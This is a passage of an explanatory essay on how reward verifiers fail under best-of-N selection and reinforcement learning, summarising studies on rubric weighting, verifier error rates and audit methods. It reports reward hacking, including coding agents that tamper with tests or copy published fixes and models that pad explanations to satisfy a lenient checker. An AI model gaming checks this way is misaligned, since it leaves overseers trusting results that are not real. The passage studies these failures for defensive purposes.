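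To look for omissions in the rubric, the panel compared the untrained model with the medical model trained under the stronger judge. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance, 2.91 lower on concision and about one point lower on overall quality.

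The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation for the reversal. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, while the figure for the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run. The panel may also have weaknesses, but its members applied the rubric in only one of the two comparisons, so errors in applying it are unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

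Some of the evidence applies to selection, because the judges also made errors on the untrained model's answers. GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that most of the panel rejected in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 4.8% and 5.5%. Best-of-N selection could exploit these errors immediately. The loss of concision is less certain to occur under selection, because it would happen only if the generator's ordinary answers to the same prompt varied in length and the longer ones met more criteria.

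### Changing how the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the weighted sum causes much of this damage. Under a sum, an answer that misses the most important decision can make up the points with easy additions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage, the score on criteria written for each case, and appropriateness, the score on separate physician-written criteria that the model never trained on. A language model judged both.

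| Training score | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must fully hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, whereas shortening the answers recovered almost none. The full method, ProRubric, also ends each group with a failure clause, which names a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Failure clauses can extend the proxy to faults that no original criterion mentions. Removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

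All the trained models remained well below the untrained one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap to the sum across groups, which still rewards extra material. But a version with a single group, and so no sum, reached only 36.9. Omitted qualities and judging errors probably explain some of the gap, although the single-group version also gave the model a weaker signal to learn from.

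With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rose by 16 in creative and other writing. True quality was hard to measure. When two judges compared science answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

These models were also trained on the proxy, but one test involved no training and is closer to selection. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each score changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation subtracted only 0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed scores by about one point. If a pool contained both the original answer and a version with both edits, best-of-N would tend to choose the edited version, which lacks the key recommendation. Under ProRubric,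 the two edits changed the score by +2.2 and −2.2, so they would roughly cancel out. A developer can run this kind of test on any verifier before using it.

### Scoring on random subsets of criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) left the criteria unchanged but removed a random subset from the score at each training step. It removed the same subset for all answers to a prompt, so their scores remained comparable. This is meant to make shortcuts harder for training to reinforce, because a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns nothing whenever that criterion is absent.

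Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used as a stand-in for true quality. Under the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The science model lost about 22 points after its peak.

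Dropping half the criteria left the peaks about the same but reduced the later decline. Between steps 400 and 600, the true score averaged 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science. The advantage lasted when training continued for two full passes through the data. It was weaker or absent in some of the smaller models, and dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

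This benefit depends on training the model many times on changing subsets of the criteria, so it does not carry over directly to a single selection. Scoring a pool on one random subset would mostly add noise, and averaging the scores over many subsets would approximately restore the original ranking. Dropout also cannot reveal a missing quality, because every subset comes from the same list. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately, because otherwise a near-duplicate kept rewarding the same shortcut. This finding is more useful for selection, because a developer who adds reworded versions of an existing criterion to a best-of-N score would likewise give it more weight without covering anything new.

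### Checking how an agent reached its result

Tests of a program's behaviour don't show how the program was produced. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes coding agents that passed tests by finding the published fix, tampering with the tests or fitting their code to the visible tests. The team trained its agents on test results and added two checks. One removed tasks whose instructions were unclear or did not match their tests, and the other monitored the agent's actions for shortcuts. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, the rate of issues resolved through shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the rate resolved without them rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

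This is strong evidence that a check on a new property can help, though the figures depend on how well the team could detect shortcuts. Judging whether tests match the instructions was itself difficult. With access to the reference solution, the judge scored 81 out of 100 on this task, compared with 91 for judging whether the instructions were clear. (The score, called F1, combines precision with the share of true cases found.)

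The effect on selection would probably be much smaller. In the team's analysis of attempts on training tasks, agents retrieved a solution in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so they made up about 5.2% of passing attempts. Choosing at random among passing attempts would raise the share of retrieved solutions by less than one percentage point, although the increase could be larger on individual tasks.

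The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers must keep improving the verifier too. In best-of-N selection with an unchanged generator, updating the verifier is justified only if increasing N exposes flaws that the verifier doesn't check for.

### Widening once or updating

The best argument for updating the proxy is that people often cannot say everything they want from an output until they see one that lacks it. A developer who widens the proxy once can cover only the omissions they think of beforehand. The highest-scoring outputs in a large pool show what else the score misses. The developer can compare these with random outputs without using the rubric, add a check for whatever is worse in the high-scoring ones, and select again from the same pool.

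This procedure partly answers Neth's objection. Reviewers only need to notice that the selected outputs are worse overall and identify a likely reason, without measuring every quality. Updating the score is also easier than in training, because the generator is fixed and a new score cannot cause it to produce new kinds of faults.

However, updating the checks takes repeated expert review, and each new check can introduce another trade-off, as completeness did in the three-quality example. Reviewers should judge whether a new check catches the fault that prompted it and improves the selected output as a whole. If the omitted qualities barely vary with the score, or N is small, one round of added checks may be enough.

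The training experiments do not show which approach is better for best-of-N. A direct test would take tasks that nobody had used to write criteria and draw perhaps 10,000 outputs per task from one generator. It would score the outputs with the original rubric, with that rubric plus a set of criteria written in advance, and with that rubric plus the same number of criteria added over several rounds of review. Experts would spend equal time on the two expanded rubrics. Reviewers who had not seen any of the rubrics would then rate the outputs each one selected at increasing values of N.

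If true quality with the one-time additions still peaked and then fell, but at a larger N than before, the additions would have postponed the failure. If true quality kept rising with the updated rubric up to the largest N, the updates would have removed the failure within that range. If the two approaches performed equally well, the repeated reviews would not be worth the extra work.

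## Whether a verifier's error rates hold when the generator changes

A verifier's error rates describe how it handles one generator's outputs. A new generator gets different things wrong, so checks that were good enough for the old one may accept too many of the new one's mistakes.

### Stronger generators and fixed tests

In the HumanEval+ result described earlier, false-accept rates rose with model accuracy across 17 models, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+ and the same ordering for the public tests in CodeContests. A likely reason is that short test suites catch crude errors, which strong models seldom make, but miss subtler ones, such as mishandling an unusual input.

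This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues that a smaller share of passing programs are wrong when the model is stronger, because stronger models also write fewer wrong programs. If a generator improves from 20% to 80% correct and the true-accept rate stays the same, the false-accept rate could rise from 2% to 32% without lowering precision.

Even if a generator upgrade raises average precision, precision may fall on the hardest tasks. Suppose the old and new generators are both right 10% of the time on a hard task, and the tests accept 90% of correct programs. If the false-accept rate on that task rises from 10% to 30%, precision drops from 50% to 25%.

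For verifiers that return a score, Iyengar attributes the effect to the threshold. Wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama 3.1 70B passed a fixed threshold more often than those from Llama 3.1 8B for 16 of 19 reward models. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19 reward models, about what chance would produce. The reward models had been giving higher scores to the larger model's answers, right and wrong alike. A developer cannot correct pass-or-fail tests this way.

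If a verifier raises or lowers all of a generator's scores by the same amount, picking the highest-scoring output from that generator gives the same result, because the ranking stays the same. The shift can matter when a system pools outputs from two generators, because the stronger model's wrong answers may outrank the weaker model's correct ones.

A model's size is a poor guide to how often a verifier will wrongly accept its solutions. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and human marking of mathematics solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, had a lower false-positive rate than the much larger, general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the rate was higher on harder benchmarks.

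### How a sound check can appear to fail

Re-measuring each check on the new generator's outputs is an obvious precaution, but one common method can mislead. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks where success requires two properties, each scored by a separate check. In its GSM8K test, an answer had to be correct and appear in a box, a standard way of marking the final answer.

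Suppose that a developer audits the box check by measuring how well its scores separate successful outputs from failed ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The audit then goes wrong as follows:

1. At first, many outputs fail because they have no box. The check scores them below the successes, so the AUC is high.
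2. Training teaches the generator to box its answers, and most of the remaining failures are boxed but wrong.
3. The check cannot separate boxed wrong answers from boxed correct ones, and was never meant to. The AUC therefore drifts towards 0.5, although the check still detects missing boxes.

Writing g for the share of failures that have a box,

AUC = (1 − g) × A_own + g × A_cross,

where A_own compares successes with unboxed failures and A_cross compares them with boxed failures. A perfect box check has an A_own of 1 and an A_cross of 0.5, so its AUC is 1 − g/2. Cieślak and Łubiński measured these quantities before and after training a Qwen2.5 model on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers.

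| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a box | 42% | 98% |
| Answers both boxed and correct | 30% | 65% |
| Failures that have a box (g) | 16% | 96% |
| AUC against unboxed failures (A_own) | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| AUC against all failures | 0.92 | 0.51 |

With g at 96%, an overall AUC of 0.51 is compatible with any value of A_own from 0 to 1, but a developer who saw only the last row would conclude that the check had stopped working.

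The audit can even score a worse check higher. In another task, the generator designed simulated engines that had to be feasible and have the right mass. A learned feasibility check had an A_own of 0.966 and an A_cross of 0.519, because its scores also carried a little information about mass. By the formula above, the audit ranks this check above a perfect one whenever g exceeds 0.64, and g was 0.97 after training.

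### Retraining a check on the new outputs

A low audit score might prompt a developer to retrain the check on the new generator's outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on electrocardiogram recordings. The generator chose settings for a program that had to detect heartbeats accurately and stay within limits on delay, computation and memory. The check for these limits was almost perfect before retraining.

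Each version of the check filtered 16 candidates, and the remaining candidate with the highest score for accuracy was chosen. The table shows the results for a Llama generator and a check built from decision trees, the combination with the largest rise in broken limits. The AUC measures how well the check detects broken limits in the original generator's outputs.

| Version of the check | AUC | Selected programs that break a limit | Selected programs that succeed |
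|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 15.1% | 49.5% |
| Retrained on overall success | 0.57 | 20.6% | 44.7% |
| Retrained on compliance with the limits | 0.77 | 17.7% | 47.8% |
| Retrained on compliance, with old outputs added | 1.00 | 15.1% | 49.5% |

Even with a perfect check, about 15% of selections break a limit, because some sets of 16 contain no compliant program. Retraining the check on overall success made it predict success instead of compliance. Training it on compliance labels fixes that problem, but the trained generator broke limits so rarely that the new data had few examples the check should reject. Adding outputs from the old generator supplied more of them.

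Retraining on overall success lowered the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points with both generators and both types of check. On outputs from a third generator, the check's AUC fell by 0.29 to 0.51. This retraining did not reliably raise the audit score that would have prompted it. Retraining on compliance alone did clear harm only in the combination shown. These results come from one benchmark, small checks and a property that a program can compute exactly, so the effect on a language-model judge could differ.

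The repair is to audit each check on failures of the property it covers. A developer can label a sample of failed outputs by cause and calculate A_own directly. This gets more expensive as the generator improves. With g at 96%, only one failed output in 25 is of any use. If there are too few, the developer can add stored failures from the old generator to make two mixtures with known values of g, measure the AUC on each, and solve

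A_own = (g₂ × AUC₁ − g₁ × AUC₂) / (g₂ − g₁).

For example, an AUC of 0.9 at g = 0.2 and 0.6 at g = 0.8 gives an A_own of 1, which shows only that the check still catches the old generator's errors. The new generator's errors may be harder to detect. In one of Cieślak and Łubiński's tests, A_own fell from 0.965 to 0.821 on unfamiliar outputs.

### Selecting with a flawed verifier and training on it

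Developers can use the same verifier to select outputs and to train the generator, and its errors affect the two uses differently. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) compares these uses with OLMo 2 1B on GSM8K. The original verifier compared each final answer with the known one. Hou either reversed a random share of its verdicts or replaced it with a check of the answer's format.

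To test selection, Hou drew 32 answers to each of 512 questions. Choosing among them with a perfect verifier would have raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%. To test training, Hou ran 80 steps of reinforcement learning and measured accuracy on one answer to each of 1,319 other questions. Training with the accurate verifier raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. The table shows how much of each gain remained with a degraded verifier.

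| Verifier | Selection | Training (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 14% | 61% and 83% |
| Format only | Almost none | 30% and 16% |

Selection is affected more because it depends on the verdict on a single output. Suppose a generator answers some question correctly 5% of the time. With 32 draws, coverage is 81%. But if the verifier misjudges 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, it accepts about twice as many wrong answers as correct ones, and selection succeeds about 32% of the time.

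Training combines many verdicts. If the verifier reverses a share ε of them, the average reward is

(1 − 2ε) × c + ε,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With ε at 10%, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favours correct answers. Hou's training method also compares eight answers at a time, subtracting their mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Hou argues that this cancels the shift and the weaker contrast, leaving only some extra randomness. The cancellation is approximate, because the method rescales the noisy rewards and not their averages.

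The experiment was small. Hou trained on the accurate verifier only once, and the 30% training figures come from a different set of questions at an earlier step. The retained shares are therefore rough, but the gap between selection and training at 10% is large.

### Random and systematic errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training tolerates random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP programming problems, using test results as the reward. For each group of attempts at a problem, they reversed all the test results together with a fixed probability. At error rates up to 20%, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached with accurate results. At 30% it was about two points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, with a 95% interval at the 20% error rate that runs from a loss of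 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group's results pushes one training update in the wrong direction. If this happens 20% of the time, the average update still points in the right direction, with about 60% of its original strength. The same errors would be much worse for selection, because on one task in five the verifier would reject every correct output and accept every wrong one.

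Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why access rules had allowed or blocked a request by citing which of the request's ten features mattered. Because the rules were programs, they could calculate exactly which features mattered and score every explanation accurately. They then trained the model using rewards from flawed verifiers. One of these rewarded explanations for citing enough features to settle the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones.

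Training on the flawed verifier raised its score to 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. Training on the accurate score raised that score to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs. Random misreading of the citations weakened training but did not cause padding. In all ten replication runs, the true score ended lower after training on the flawed verifier than after training on the accurate score, though the gap varied.

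Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the condition for such a decline. Let A be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and h the share of those that are wrong. The generator is then correct A × (1 − h) of the time. Training raises A, but correctness falls whenever

A × (rate at which h rises) > (1 − h) × (rate at which A rises).

If acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, the share of all outputs that are both accepted and correct falls from 54% to 49%. As accepted errors become more common, they also have more influence on each update, so the problem can reinforce itself.

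These findings differ mainly in the kind of error. With random errors, no type of wrong output passes reliably, so the generator cannot learn to produce one, whereas with systematic errors, some type passes nearly every time and training can make it more common. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted the test results. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% with the real tests. The judges differed in accuracy as well as in the kinds of errors they made, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of systematic errors.

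When a verifier accepts or rejects outputs from a fixed generator, whether its errors are random or systematic matters less at first. Two verifiers with the same true-accept and false-accept rates on a task have the same precision ceiling in either case. Random errors are easier to correct, because repeating the check averages them out. An error rate that is harmless in training can still be far too high for selection.

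### Generators trained on similar checks

A fixed generator cannot learn a verifier's flaws during best-of-N selection, however large N is. But if its developer trained it on similar checks, its outputs may already exploit those flaws.

Suppose that 50% of a generator's outputs are correct, 5% are wrong but fool the verifier, and the verifier rejects the other 45%. The false-accept rate is 10% and the precision ceiling is 91%. Training on this verifier could have either of two effects:

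- **All accepted outputs become more common by the same factor.** By the time the verifier rejects only 10% of outputs, the false-accept rate has risen to 45%, but the ceiling is still 91%.
- **Outputs that fool the verifier grow faster.** If 60% of outputs are now correct and 20% fool the verifier, a single draw is better than before, but the ceiling has dropped to 75%.

The first effect may partly explain why stronger models have higher false-accept rates, since training on tests removes the errors that tests catch.

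There is some evidence that learned flaws persist. Arunkumar and colleagues found that their model kept padding its explanations when they tested it on 14 real access policies. They did not test whether this made best-of-N selection worse.

Cieślak and Łubiński came closer to testing this in their GSM8K experiment, because they used the same two checks to choose the training pairs and to select among 16 answers. Training raised coverage from 87% to 93%, but best-of-16 success fell from 73% to 67%. Selection captured 76% of the possible gain over a single draw before training and 9% afterwards.

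The cause seems to be that a box no longer indicated a correct answer. Before training, about 72% of boxed answers were correct, compared with 60% of all answers, so choosing a boxed answer improved correctness as well as format. Training taught the model to box nearly every answer but raised the share of correct answers only to 65%.

The rule for combining checks can also stop working well. In the engine task, 46% of the sets of 16 designs contained a successful one after training, but adding the two scores selected a successful design only 11% of the time. Discarding designs that were probably infeasible and then choosing the one closest to the target mass raised the success rate to 44%, with the same checks and designs.

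Neither experiment measures how much training a generator against a verifier raises the verifier's false-accept rate in later selection. A direct test would train two generators from the same model to similar accuracy, using the verifier in training only one of them, and then compare the share of each generator's wrong outputs that the verifier accepts.

### What to measure after changing models

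After changing models, a developer should draw a new sample of outputs on representative tasks and label some of the ones the verifier accepts. With 200 labelled outputs from different tasks, a precision estimate near 90% is accurate to within about four percentage points. Hard tasks need a separate estimate because the average can hide a fall in precision on them. If the verifier produces scores, it may need a new threshold, and if the system selects the highest-scoring output, the developer needs to label a new set of top-scoring outputs. If the system combines several checks, the developer also has to measure how many of the new model's wrong outputs pass all of them.

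The labels have to come from a source more reliable than the verifier. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of training, including every output and verdict, would look the same whether or not the accepted outputs were correct. A higher acceptance rate is therefore not evidence that the new generator is better. They propose obtaining true labels for some accepted outputs and using them to correct the training. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

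A developer who controls the training can also keep one check out of it and use that check only for selection. The generator then cannot learn to exploit flaws unique to that check, though it may still learn to exploit flaws it shares with the training checks.
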